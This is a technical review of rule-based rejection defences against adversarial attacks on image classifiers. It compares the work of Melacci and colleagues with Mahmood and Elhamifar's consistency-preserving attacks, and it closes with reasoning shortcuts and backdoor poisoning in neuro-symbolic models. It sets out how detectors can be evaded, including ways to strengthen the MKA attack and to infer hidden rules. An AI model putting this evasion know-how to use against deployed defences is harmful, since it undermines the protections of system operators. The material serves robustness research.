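If a classifier shows only one label, the rejection test has to compare the main classes with the hidden auxiliary classes. For ANIMALS, the network has 33 outputs, but the user sees only one of seven animals. If an attack turns a zebra into a penguin, the hidden outputs may still include "ungulate", "white" and "black stripes". Under one of the rules, an animal with these three properties is a zebra, so the constraint loss rises and the system can reject the image. Standard attacks on single-label classifiers target only the main classes and change the hidden outputs only by accident. Hiding the outputs gives no protection against an attacker who has a copy of the network and knows the rules.

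In this setting the test now adds work, as Melacci and colleagues acknowledge, because the network has to learn classes that the user never asked for. The additional computation is small if, as in their networks, all the classes share every layer except the last. Labelling is likely to add more work, because someone has to mark wheels and saddles in the training photographs before a network can learn to recognise them.

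Some auxiliary labels require no image-by-image annotation because they follow from the main class. Every beaver in CIFAR-100 is an aquatic mammal, so a short list matching classes to groups is enough to label all the images. But these labels add no information beyond the main class, and the network can learn to predict both from the same features, which encourages pairing. Labels for parts or traits that vary from one photograph to the next make the network more likely to use separate evidence. They are therefore probably more useful for detecting attacks, but they take more work to collect.

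## Rule-based rejection against transferred attacks

Melacci and colleagues tested their method with transfer attacks that ignore the rules. The rejection test works if the target model assigns inconsistent labels to the transferred examples.

### Images, rules and networks

The experiments use three image datasets. Most training images have no labels, and in two of the datasets even the labelled images are missing most of their labels.

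| Collection | Main classes | Auxiliary classes | Training images | Test images | Share of training images labelled | Labels missing on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 7 | 26 | 5,808 | 1,243 | 30% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30% | 0% |
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 44 | 7,072 | 1,515 | 30% | 70% |

The ANIMALS rules mostly infer a kind of animal from its traits. The CIFAR-100 rules link each main class to its broader group in both directions. For example, a beaver is an aquatic mammal, and an aquatic mammal is a beaver, dolphin, otter, seal or whale. In PASCAL-Part, a handlebar implies a bicycle or a motorbike, and a bicycle implies at least one of its parts. A photograph in this collection can show several objects, so no rule treats them as mutually exclusive. Boats, chairs, sofas and tables have no listed parts, so an attack that turns a chair into a sofa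 breaks no rule.

Every classifier starts from a ResNet50 network already trained on ImageNet. The simpler version trains only a new last layer for the task, while the fine-tuned version also trains the last convolutional layer. The ANIMALS photographs come from ImageNet, so ResNet50 may have already been trained on many of them, which would help explain a clean accuracy of almost 99%.

The attacker knows the target's design and trains a substitute on a different sample of the data. The attack then lowers the logit of the true main class $p$ and raises that of the highest-scoring wrong main class $n$:

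$$\min_{x'} \; \big[\, l_p(x') - l_n(x') \,\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The attack takes 50 steps of projected gradient descent and ignores the auxiliary classes. In one example, with ε = 1, it changed the predicted class from albatross to ostrich, but it also raised the constraint loss above the threshold, so the classifier rejected the image.

This is a strong transfer attack in one respect. If the substitute also starts from the ImageNet version of ResNet50, it shares most of its weights with the target, whereas a real attacker might have to guess the design. But the main comparisons use small budgets, ε = 0.5 for ANIMALS and ε = 0.03 for CIFAR-100. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-100 image, a change of 0.03 alters each colour value by about a seventh of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. RobustBench's usual L2 budget for images of that size is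 0.5, about 17 times as large.

### How the experiments score a rejection

Melacci and colleagues count rejecting an attacked image as correct and rejecting an unaltered one as an error, as Sotgiu and colleagues did for Neural Rejection. An image that the classifier rejects with or without an attack therefore counts as an error when clean and as a success when attacked. This is how the fine-tuned ANIMALS classifier that uses rules in both training and rejection can score higher under attack (98.3%) than on clean images (93.2%).

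The scoring also gives credit for rejecting images on which the attack failed or that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. It does not measure how often a user under attack receives the right label. Without rejection, the same network labels 76.7% of the attacked ANIMALS images correctly, so it can label no more than that correctly when it is allowed to reject. It must reject at least 21.6% of the images.

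The accuracy gained by switching on rejection is a useful measure that avoids some of these problems. In a transfer attack, the altered images are the same whether or not the target can reject, and rejecting a correctly labelled attacked image leaves the score unchanged. The gain therefore equals the share of attacked images that were misclassified and that the test caught.

### Results for the fine-tuned classifier

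The table shows percentage accuracy on the main classes under the multi-label attack. The comparison method is Neural Rejection, which rejects images whose inner-layer activity is far from that of the training data.

| Defence | ANIMALS, clean | ANIMALS, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 51.6 |
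| Rule-based rejection | 92.7 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.1 |
| Rules in training and rejection | 93.2 | 98.3 | 56.7 | 60.2 |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6 | 91.0 | 59.7 | 58.0 |

On ANIMALS, the rejection test clearly detects attacks. Without rules in training, the attacked classifier gets 48.8% of the images wrong, and rejection catches 77% of these errors (37.7 percentage points). With rules in training, it catches 93%. The previous section suggested that a network trained with the rules might also satisfy them on attacked images, making attacks harder to detect. If this happened here, the effect did not outweigh the benefit of a lower constraint loss on clean images.

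Training with the rules also raised accuracy from 51.2% to 76.7% even when no inputs were rejected. Part of this gain may come from a poorer match between the attacker's substitute network and the target. The attacker does not know the rules and trains the substitute without them, so it will resemble a target trained with the rules less than one trained without them. In the simpler version of the classifier, where only the last layer can adapt to the rules, the gain was 2.4 points.

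Rule-based rejection lowers accuracy on clean ANIMALS images from 98.6% to 92.7%, so the classifier withholds a correct answer for about 73 of the 1,243 test photographs. If an unnecessary rejection were as bad as a wrong label, adding rejection to the ordinary classifier would be worthwhile only if more than about 14% of inputs were attacks of this kind. Neural Rejection did not measurably reduce accuracy on the same clean images and did slightly better under attack, at 91.0% against 88.9%.

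Using the rules in both training and rejection beat Neural Rejection on both collections, but the comparison is not like for like. Melacci and colleagues applied Neural Rejection only to classifiers trained without the rules. Neural Rejection also rejected fewer correctly labelled clean images, so a stricter threshold might have improved its score under attack.

The ranking also depends on the network. In the simpler version, Neural Rejection scored 98.0% on ANIMALS and 49.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.2% and 40.7% for using rules in both training and rejection. Giving the rules more weight in training raised the latter scores to 93.4% and 45.4%, still below those of Neural Rejection.

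### Attacks that happen to obey the rules

Melacci and colleagues also transferred the four attacks in AutoAttack, none of which uses the rules. The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of the fine-tuned ANIMALS classifier at ε = 0.5.

| Attack | No defence | Rule-based rejection | Rules in training and rejection | Neural Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 47.2 | 66.9 | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 75.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
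| FAB-T | 95.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Square Attack | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |

APGD-CE was the most effective of the transferred attacks. The combined defence's robust accuracy against these attacks is therefore at most 82.2%, well below the 98.3% measured with the multi-label attack.

Plots of the ANIMALS examples, made with the simpler network, suggest why. Many APGD-CE examples had a very wrong main label but a low constraint loss, so their labels were wrong but consistent, even though the attack does not optimise for consistency. Examples from FAB-T, which stops close to the boundary between classes, mostly broke the rules and were easy to reject. Hardly any attack produced a moderately wrong answer that still satisfied the rules. This agrees with the earlier argument that scores usually pass through an inconsistent region when they move from one consistent set of labels to another.

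The exclusivity rule, which requires exactly one main class to apply, may account for much of the detection because it has a weight of 10. Suppose an attack only partly transfers and leaves "albatross" at 0.5 and "ostrich" at 0.6, with the other main classes near zero. The penalty for this rule is then 0.56, which adds 5.6 to the constraint loss. Completely breaking a rule about feathers or flight would add only 1. A simple measure of whether one main class stands out might therefore detect many of the same attacks, but Melacci and colleagues report no test with the exclusivity rule alone.

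### Why CIFAR-100 gains less

On CIFAR-100, rejection raised the attacked classifier's accuracy from 48.4% to 55.1% without rules in training, and from 51.6% to 60.2% with them. It caught only 13% of the errors in the first case and 18% in the second.

According to Melacci and colleagues, the gain was small because the network often predicted the group that matched its wrong main class. The rules cover only this simple hierarchy, not features such as fins, fur or colour, so a wrong prediction has little else to contradict. The constraint loss on clean CIFAR-100 images is also fairly high, which requires a higher threshold.

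Even the small gain may owe little to detecting attacks. Square Attack barely affected the fine-tuned classifier trained without rules when transferred to it, with accuracy at 59.5% compared with 59.4% on clean images. Rejection still raised the score to 66.2%, the same increase of 6.7 percentage points as under the multi-label attack. This is probably because the test rejects many photographs that the classifier gets wrong even when they are unaltered, and the scoring counts these rejections as successes once the photographs have been altered.

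The clean results fit this explanation. Rejection lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, and rejecting a further 6.7 points of errors would bring total rejections to 8.7% of images, within the 10% limit used to set the threshold. For the classifier trained with rules, the corresponding gains are 6.1 points under Square Attack and 8.6 under the multi-label attack, so detecting the attack itself can account for at most a few points. The rules seem to help flag ordinary mistakes, which is useful in itself. On ANIMALS, where the classifier makes few ordinary mistakes, this effect is at most a point or two.

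### Object parts and unreliable rules

For PASCAL-Part, Melacci and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the classifier finds. Training the fine-tuned classifier with the rules raised this score for the main classes on clean images from 70.4% to 75.0%. Under transferred attacks, rejection helped classifiers trained with or without the rules, but worked better on those trained without them.

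Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts. When the network wrongly detects a part in an unlabelled training image, the rules can reinforce the mistake. For example, if it detects a handlebar on a sofa, it can reduce the penalty by also predicting a bicycle, which makes the prediction consistent but more wrong. Training with the rules reduced average constraint loss on clean test images from 2.45 to 0.84, and some of that reduction may reflect mistakes that had become consistent in this way. A network trained without the rules is not penalised for inconsistent errors.

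### Missing and wrong rules

Real rule sets will be incomplete, so Melacci and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned ANIMALS classifiers with fewer rules and attacked them at ε = 0.5. Removing every rule that mentions mammals leaves nine of the 16 if-then rules, removing those about birds leaves 11, and removing both groups leaves four. When the classifier could reject inputs, larger rule sets gave better results, but even the smallest set did better than no rejection. The heavily weighted exclusivity rule mentions neither mammals nor birds, so it stayed in every set, which may be why so few other rules were enough.

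They also tried three ways of corrupting the rules:

- They changed four rules to make them wrong, so that, for example, feathers implied a mammal.
- They added four false rules, such as one that makes every white animal with black stripes a penguin.
- They loosened four rules, so that a white ungulate with black stripes could be either a zebra or a tiger.

Rejection still improved accuracy under attack in all three cases, though slightly less than with correct rules. Adding false rules did more harm than changing existing ones, and loosening rules did the most harm. The loosened rules are still true, since every zebra is "a zebra or a tiger", but they are less useful because they allow more wrong answers. How much the rules exclude can therefore matter more than whether they are all correct.

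The test can still work with some false rules because it adds up the penalties for all the rules, including the correct ones. Setting the threshold on clean images may also help. If every zebra breaks the false rule about penguins, the loss on ordinary zebras rises, and the threshold must rise too to keep rejections below 10%. This limits false alarms but makes the test less sensitive to attacks on other animals. With all three corrupted sets, rejection worked better on a classifier trained without the rules, which had not learned the false ones. A developer who doubts some of the rules might therefore do better to use the rules only for rejection.

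Melacci and colleagues also multiplied and divided the threshold by powers of ten, up to 100,000. Low thresholds rejected many clean images, while high ones let attacks through. The value chosen on validation images was a fair compromise. Steps of a factor of ten are too coarse to show whether a slightly different threshold would have kept most of the protection with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. All the tests of missing rules, wrong rules and thresholds used one collection and one budget.

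### Independent evidence

A brief search found no independent replication of these experiments and no rule-based detector of adversarial examples from 2025 or 2026. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) ran the closest independent test in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, checking predicted labels against a hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The check has no threshold and reports an attack if, for instance, a classifier predicts "vehicle" without any particular kind of vehicle.

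The experiments tested attacks on three multi-label classifiers, using two photograph collections, Pascal-VOC with 35 labels and NUS-WIDE with 116. The attacks were computed directly on the target with an L-infinity budget of 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Each attack was designed to remove one label. One version ignored the other labels, and the second was also designed to keep them unchanged. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the full check detected.

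| Collection | Attack on other labels | ML-GCN | TResNet-L | Binary relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | Ignores them | 71.9 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Pascal-VOC | Keeps them unchanged | 94.9 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | Ignores them | 95.2 | 58.9 | 79.5 |
| NUS-WIDE | Keeps them unchanged | 84.2 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

Keeping the other labels unchanged often reveals the attack, because removing "boat" while keeping its parent classes creates a contradiction. When the attack ignored the other labels, the check worked best on ML-GCN, the only one of the three classifiers built to learn relationships among labels. This resembles the ANIMALS result, where rejection caught more errors after training with the rules.

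These figures support the idea that attacks that ignore the rules often break them, even when the attacker has the target's weights. But Mahmood and Elhamifar do not report how often unaltered images fail the check, so it is unclear from the detection rates whether the check would be usable. Their strongest attack, which respected the hierarchy, was never detected.

Later work has mostly gone in other directions. *LESSON* (2024), which attacks systems that locate false data in power grids, notes that multi-label adversarial examples have received far less study than single-label ones, and cites one defence based on domain knowledge and one based on randomised smoothing. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) extended consistent attacks to classifiers with thousands of labels. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) does use broken rules as a warning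 sign, but to find anomalous inputs, such as scenes whose objects do not belong together, rather than inputs altered by an attacker. Its small neural networks learn logical operations such as "and" and can be combined into larger rules.

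## Attackers who can see the model and the rules

The transferred attacks took no account of the rules. To test the worst case, Melacci and colleagues designed a knowledge-aware attack for an attacker who has the target's weights, the full list of rules and the details of the rejection test. The fine-tuned ANIMALS classifier that used rules in both training and rejection scored 98.3% against the transferred attack and 60.7% against the knowledge-aware attack.

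### An attack with a penalty for contradictions

The attack's name is MKA, short for multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack. It looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\max(l_p(x'), -\kappa) - \min(l_n(x'), \kappa) + \alpha\,\varphi(x') \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

As in the transferred version, $l_p$ is the logit of the true main class and $l_n$ is the highest logit among the wrong ones. The third term is new and contains the constraint loss φ, weighted by α. The attacker can compute the gradient of φ as easily as the defender can during training.

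If a photograph shows several objects, the attack works on one pair of classes at a time. It lowers the lowest logit among the true classes and raises the highest logit among the absent classes, since these are the easiest to change. When a logit passes the limit κ, the attack picks another class.

Melacci and colleagues set κ to 2 when the attacker knows the rules. Once the true class's logit is below −2 (a score of 0.12) and the wrong class's logit is above 2 (a score of 0.88), the first two terms together stay at −4, and the attack can only improve its result by reducing the constraint loss.

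The two fake cats from the four-rule example both start as a photograph of a motorbike and end with a "cat" score of 0.90 and a "motorbike" score of 0.05, so the logit terms come to −4 for each. The crude fake has a constraint loss of 0.91 and the coherent one 0.14. With α = 0.1, the totals are −3.91 and −3.99. The attack selects the coherent fake because its total is lower, and the classifier accepts it.

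Melacci and colleagues traced the attack on one photograph of an albatross, with ε = 1. The predicted class soon changed to ostrich, and the constraint loss rose as the scores passed through an inconsistent region. The attack then brought the loss back below the threshold while keeping the label "ostrich", so the classifier accepted the image. The attack that ignored the rules also produced an image labelled "ostrich", but the classifier rejected it.

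### Results with full knowledge

The table gives the fine-tuned classifiers' accuracy, in percent, when the attacker has the weights. The budgets are again an L2 distance of 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100, and rejecting an attacked image still counts as correct. APGD-CE and targeted APGD come from AutoAttack and do not use the rules.

| Defence | ANIMALS, MKA | ANIMALS, APGD-CE | ANIMALS, targeted APGD | CIFAR-100, MKA | CIFAR-100, APGD-CE | CIFAR-100, targeted APGD |
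|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| Rules in training | 31.7 | 51.1 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Rule-based rejection | 39.3 | 36.8 | 90.0 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Rules in training and rejection | 60.7 | 66.6 | 97.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 41.1 |
| Neural Rejection | 37.3 | 38.3 | 87.3 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 30.4 |

On ANIMALS, adding rejection to the ordinary classifier raised its accuracy by 13.7 percentage points under MKA and by 37.7 points under the transferred attack. When the classifier had also trained with the rules, rejection raised its accuracy under MKA by 29 points. Again, training with the rules did not seem to make attacks harder to detect on this collection.

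Rule-based rejection alone (39.3%) did about as well as Neural Rejection (37.3%), which uses no rules. The combined defence did much better than either. However, Neural Rejection was again trained without rules, so the results are not directly comparable.

The advantage of the combined defence also depends on the network. In the simpler version, where only the last layer was trained on the new task, the combined defence scored 56.8% under MKA and Neural Rejection scored 55.5%. Under APGD-CE, the combined defence scored 47.8% and Neural Rejection scored 58.5%.

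The defence helped little on CIFAR-100. Rejection alone added 2.1 points under MKA, and the combined defence reached 37.6%, compared with 59.4% for the undefended classifier on clean images. An attacker can still change the prediction to another class in the same group, and could do more damage than these figures show with a more realistic budget.

MKA always gets past the test if the budget is large enough. Across the range of budgets tested on ANIMALS, an attacker needed larger perturbations to do the same damage to classifiers trained with the rules. On CIFAR-100, this was true only for small budgets. When Melacci and colleagues repeated the attack on ANIMALS classifiers with four to 16 if-then rules, accuracy varied slightly, with no clear trend, whereas larger rule sets had helped against transferred attacks.

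### Attackers who ignore the rules

An attacker may have a copy of the weights without knowing that the system checks rules. The four attacks in AutoAttack represent this case. Targeted APGD reduced the undefended ANIMALS classifier's accuracy to 12.9%, lower than any other attack did, but rule-based rejection raised it to 90.0%. Against FAB-T, rejection raised accuracy from 20.0% to 99.7%. Square Attack barely affected the undefended classifier, which still scored 96.3%, so a high score against it is weak evidence that the defence works.

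APGD-CE reduced the same classifier with rejection to 36.8%, compared with 39.3% under MKA, even though APGD-CE does nothing to make the labels consistent. Melacci and colleagues tested five ANIMALS classifiers with rule-based rejection, three simpler and two fine-tuned. APGD-CE did more damage than MKA to all of them except the fine-tuned classifier trained with the rules.

Melacci and colleagues give two reasons. APGD-CE searches better than MKA, which takes 50 ordinary steps without restarts. APGD-CE also produces very confident errors, which tend to fall in regions where the classes are paired. If an image moves far enough towards "ostrich" inside the network, the outputs for related traits may change too.

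Targeted APGD uses much the same search, so the difference probably lies in its loss. An attack can raise the DLR loss by increasing the target's lead over the true class, but also by shrinking the number that divides it, the gap between the highest logit and the average of the third and fourth. Two invented results of an attack on a picture of an albatross, with "ostrich" as the target, show what this does:

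| Result | Ostrich | Albatross | Next three animals | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 1 | −5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 6 / 0.55 = 10.9 |
| Confident | 6 | −5 | −4, −4, −4 | 11 / 10 = 1.1 |

The DLR loss strongly favours the undecided result, while cross-entropy, the loss in APGD-CE, favours the confident one. In the undecided result, four different animals have scores between 0.60 and 0.73, which badly violates the heavily weighted rule that exactly one main class applies. Neural Rejection, which has no such rule, also stopped most of the targeted attacks, so a poor fit to the training data may be part of the explanation.

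On CIFAR-100, MKA was the most effective attack against all five classifiers with rule-based rejection. Its lead over APGD-CE ranged from 6.4 points on the fine-tuned classifier trained without rules to 0.2 points on the one trained with them.

### Why these figures are upper limits

An attacker who knows the rules can still use an attack that ignores them. If APGD-CE lowers accuracy more than MKA does, then MKA has missed adversarial examples within the budget, and the accuracy measured under MKA is only an upper limit on robustness. MKA also missed adversarial examples for the undefended classifier, whose accuracy was 25.6% under MKA and 12.9% under targeted APGD.

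The separate figures also don't show how accurate a defence would be against an attacker who tries every attack. Against the combined defence on ANIMALS, MKA succeeded on 39.3% of the images and APGD-CE on 33.4%. Accuracy against both together could therefore be anywhere from 27.3%, if they succeeded on entirely different images, to 60.7%, if MKA succeeded on every image that APGD-CE did. For rejection without rules in training, the lower end of the corresponding range is zero. Melacci and colleagues report an average for each attack, so the true values within these ranges are unknown.

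MKA could also be improved. An attacker only needs to get the constraint loss below the threshold τ, but MKA's objective does not include τ. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the search finds two candidates that turn the albatross into an ostrich. The first has a constraint loss of 0.35. The second has a constraint loss of 0.25, but its ostrich lead is half a logit smaller. With α = 0.1, the lower constraint loss improves the objective by only 0.01, so the attack keeps the first candidate unless the logits have already reached their limits. The classifier rejects that candidate but would have accepted the second.

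Melacci and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the one that gave the lowest objective, which was 0.1 for ANIMALS and 1 for PASCAL-Part. The constraint loss is never negative, so for any given image a smaller α always gives an objective at least as low. This criterion therefore favours small values of α, which give the rules little weight in the attack. Choosing the α that got the most wrong answers past the test would have matched the attacker's aim better.

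A stronger attack would combine APGD's search method with the constraint loss, penalise only the part of that loss above τ, and try several starting points and values of α on each image. Melacci and colleagues did not test this combination. Tramèr's reduction of detectors to classifiers does not help judge the claims, because the budgets are so small that the implied classifiers would be unremarkable.

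### Planning a consistent answer

MKA uses the gradient to identify which labels have to change. An attacker can instead work this out beforehand, as Mahmood and Elhamifar did in 2024 with GMLA (generalised multi-label attack). GMLA requires a graph that links each label to its broader and narrower labels, such as "vehicle" to "craft" and "craft" to "boat".

The attacker first chooses one or more labels to remove from the prediction. A search of the graph then finds the smallest set of labels that must change with them:

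1. Going down from the chosen label, the search marks each narrower label in the prediction for removal, unless another of its broader labels is also present.
2. Going up, it marks each broader label for removal, unless another of its narrower labels is also present.
3. It repeats these checks along each path until no more labels have to change.

In one photograph, the classifier predicted "boat", "craft", "vehicle", "person" and "organism". To remove "boat" consistently, an attacker must also remove "craft" and "vehicle", because nothing else in the picture supports them. "Person" and "organism" can stay. If the picture also contained a car, "vehicle" would stay too. The search is fast even with thousands of labels, because the work grows at most in proportion to the number of labels times the number of targets.

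The attack must then change this set without changing the other labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that adding a second loss to penalise changes to the other labels works badly, because the gradients of the two losses often point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest that the network has learned that certain labels occur together, so evidence against one is also evidence against the others.

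GMLA treats the other labels as a constraint. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the loss on the labels to change and $g_O$ the gradient of the loss on all the others. To a first approximation, a perturbation $e$ leaves the second loss unchanged if $g_O \cdot e = 0$. The attack takes the signs of $g_T$, as FGSM does, and removes the part that lies along $g_O$:

$$\nu = \mathrm{sign}(g_T), \qquad e \propto \nu - \frac{g_O \cdot \nu}{\|g_O\|_2^2}\, g_O.$$

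It then scales the result to fit an L-infinity budget and repeats the process over many steps, following the search method of APGD.

With three pixels, suppose $g_T$ = (2, 1, −3) and $g_O$ = (2, 1, 0). The signs of $g_T$ are (1, 1, −1). A step of size ε in that direction would raise the loss on the target labels by 6ε and the loss on the other labels by 3ε. Projecting this sign vector gives (−0.2, 0.4, −1). A step of size ε along the projected vector raises the target loss by only 3ε but leaves the other loss unchanged, because 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.4 = 0. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the projection can remove most of the part of the step that raises the target loss, so the attack uses a different rule, which scales each gradient to length 1 and uses the difference between them.

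The constraint applies to the total loss over all the other labels, so some of them can still change if the increases and decreases in their losses cancel out. It also holds only approximately, because the gradient changes with the image.

### How often the answers were consistent

Mahmood and Elhamifar used the same two collections as in their 2022 study and again took the hierarchy from WordNet. The attacker knew each classifier's weights and could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 (the L-infinity budget), or about two and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the percentage of attacked images on which the attack changed the single chosen label and left the prediction consistent with the hierarchy.

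| Collection | Classifier | Ignores other labels | Penalises other changes | GMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | ML-GCN | 75.5 | 68.9 | 99.4 |
| Pascal-VOC | TResNet-L | 52.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 |
| Pascal-VOC | ML-Decoder | 66.2 | 50.6 | 96.2 |
| NUS-WIDE | ML-GCN | 43.5 | 27.4 | 95.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | TResNet-L | 50.0 | 35.5 | 96.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | ML-Decoder | 56.4 | 30.4 | 84.9 |

Nearly all the attacks changed the chosen label, so most of the differences in success come from whether the resulting labels were consistent with the hierarchy. GMLA also worked when the attacker chose two labels, with rates between 82.0% and 98.8%. Checking the hierarchy would therefore stop very few GMLA attacks. It would also miss about half of the attacks that ignored the other labels, which further suggests that attackers can satisfy rules by accident.

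Even with the projection, GMLA changed 2.7% of unrelated labels in the ML-GCN experiment on Pascal-VOC. The collection has 35 labels, so this is a little under one label per image. A check that covers only broader and narrower labels can miss these changes. A rule that excludes certain combinations, such as "no vehicle is an animal", might catch some of them.

The largest test used OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels and its own official hierarchy. At a budget of 0.05, the attack that penalised other changes became much less effective as the number of chosen labels rose from one to five. GMLA still worked and changed between 0.06% and 0.32% of the unrelated labels, though 0.32% of 9,600 is still about 30 labels.

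Neither Melacci and colleagues nor Mahmood and Elhamifar tested their method against the other team's, so any comparison is tentative. Mahmood and Elhamifar checked yes-or-no labels. The constraint loss used by Melacci and colleagues also rises when scores are uncertain, so a threshold on it might reject some examples that pass the label check. Mahmood and Elhamifar's search also covers removing labels. Hiding a boat is consistent with a hierarchy, but the rules for ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 require one main class to apply, so an attacker who removed that class would have to replace it with another.

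### Can the rules stay secret?

Melacci and colleagues point out that attackers are unlikely to have the rules in many practical settings. They regard the white-box results as a worst case and leave building an attack that infers the rules as an open challenge.

Their results give a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps the defence. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in percent, to which any of their attacks reduced the fine-tuned classifiers with rejection, depending on what the attacker had access to. The last column includes the attacks from the column before it, because an attacker who has the rules can ignore them.

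| Collection and defence | Neither weights nor rules | Weights only | Weights and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, rule-based rejection | 66.9 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| ANIMALS, rules in training and rejection | 82.2 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100, rule-based rejection | 55.1 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training and rejection | 59.5 | 37.8 | 37.6 |

Hiding the weights from the attacker gained the defender between 16 and 30 points, and hiding the rules as well added at most another 6. An attack that made better use of the rules would increase the benefit of hiding them. On present evidence, though, keeping the rules secret is unlikely to give much protection once the model has leaked.

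An attacker who knows the rules but not the weights may be the most realistic kind, but the table has no column for one because Melacci and colleagues left the constraint loss out of all their transferred attacks. Mahmood and Elhamifar provide some evidence about this attacker from Pascal-VOC. They computed perturbations on one classifier, scaled them up to a budget of 0.1, and tried them on the other classifiers. GMLA transferred better than the other attacks, and its examples were the most likely to remain consistent on the new classifier. However, this experiment included only examples that had worked on the first classifier, and its budget was ten times that of the main experiments.

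Many useful rules are public. Anyone can download WordNet, which covers more than 155,000 English words. Other public sources include ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, and the OpenImages hierarchy. An attacker could easily reconstruct even the rules in Melacci and colleagues' experiments from a textbook, the published groups of CIFAR-100 and common knowledge about the parts of objects.

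An attacker may not need to know the rules. True rules hold for real ostriches, so a good classifier's predictions for an ostrich photograph should satisfy them. If the attacker alters the albatross picture until all the network's outputs match those for the ostrich photograph, the altered picture has the same constraint loss as the photograph. The network computes these outputs from its last hidden layer, so the attacker only needs to match the activity there, much as Ilyas and colleagues did when they built training images from robust features. Their images did not have to stay within a small perturbation budget, and Melacci and colleagues did not try such an attack, so it is unclear how large a perturbation it would need.

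Private knowledge, such as an engineer's, is easier to keep secret, but an attacker who can submit many inputs could learn some of it by varying one feature at a time and noting which combinations the system rejects. Carlini and Wagner's success against secret detectors also suggests caution about relying on secrecy.

### Consistent labels with the wrong meaning

The rejection test compares a network's outputs only with one another, so it cannot independently check whether the output called "feathers" responds to feathers. Research on neuro-symbolic models shows that a network's outputs can satisfy the rules perfectly while meaning something other than what their labels say.

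A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with explicit reasoning. In the most common design, the network recognises concepts in an image, and a fixed set of rules derives the answer from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which such a model gives accurate answers using concepts with unintended meanings.

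*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a self-driving car that must follow the rule of stopping for a pedestrian or a red light. The training data labels whether the car should have stopped, but not whether there was a pedestrian or a red light. The network can then learn to activate "red light" whenever it sees either one. Every decision is still correct and follows the rule, so neither measuring accuracy nor checking the rule reveals the mistake.

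The mistake matters when the rules change. Suppose a new rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the road. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the input to the reasoning step will show no pedestrians in the road, and the car may drive on.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes a task in which a model can get every concept wrong and still give the right answer. The model reads two digits and has to say whether their sum is odd. If it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on, it reads a 2 and a 4 as a 3 and a 5. Both digits are wrong, but the true sum, 6, and the model's sum, 8, are both even. The answer is right for every pair, because each swap turns an odd digit even or an even digit odd, and doing this to both digits doesn't change whether their sum is odd.

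Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can learn and the loss. Shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without direct labels for the concepts. Melacci and colleagues train their classifiers with some labels for the auxiliary classes, which should make shortcuts less likely. In ANIMALS, however, these labels are scarce, so the rules provide much of the training signal.

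The fine-tuned ANIMALS classifiers had an F1 score of about 99% over all 33 classes on clean images, but a network could score well by recognising the seven species and predicting the traits that usually go with each. An attack that raised either its "feathers" or its "ostrich" output would then raise the other too. Melacci and colleagues did not examine what image evidence each output depended on.

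Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, suggest that an attacker could in theory exploit reasoning shortcuts to corrupt a model's reasoning while keeping its outputs consistent. Their experiments instead study backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger. The experiments are still relevant because they test whether fixed rules can stop an attacker from getting a chosen answer.

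Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, with ordinary networks that had the same image-processing layers and training data. They used four reasoning tasks, including arithmetic on handwritten digits and decisions for a self-driving car, and eight backdoor settings. DeepProbLog was more robust on average, but the protection depended on whether the rules allowed the attacker's chosen answer. For example, if a system adds a digit from an image to a known 3, no misreading can make it answer 15, because the digit would have to be 12, but a trigger that makes the network read the digit as a 6 can make it answer 9. The rules gave limited protection against untargeted attacks, which aim only to disrupt the model's prediction.

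## Rules about input features and scenes

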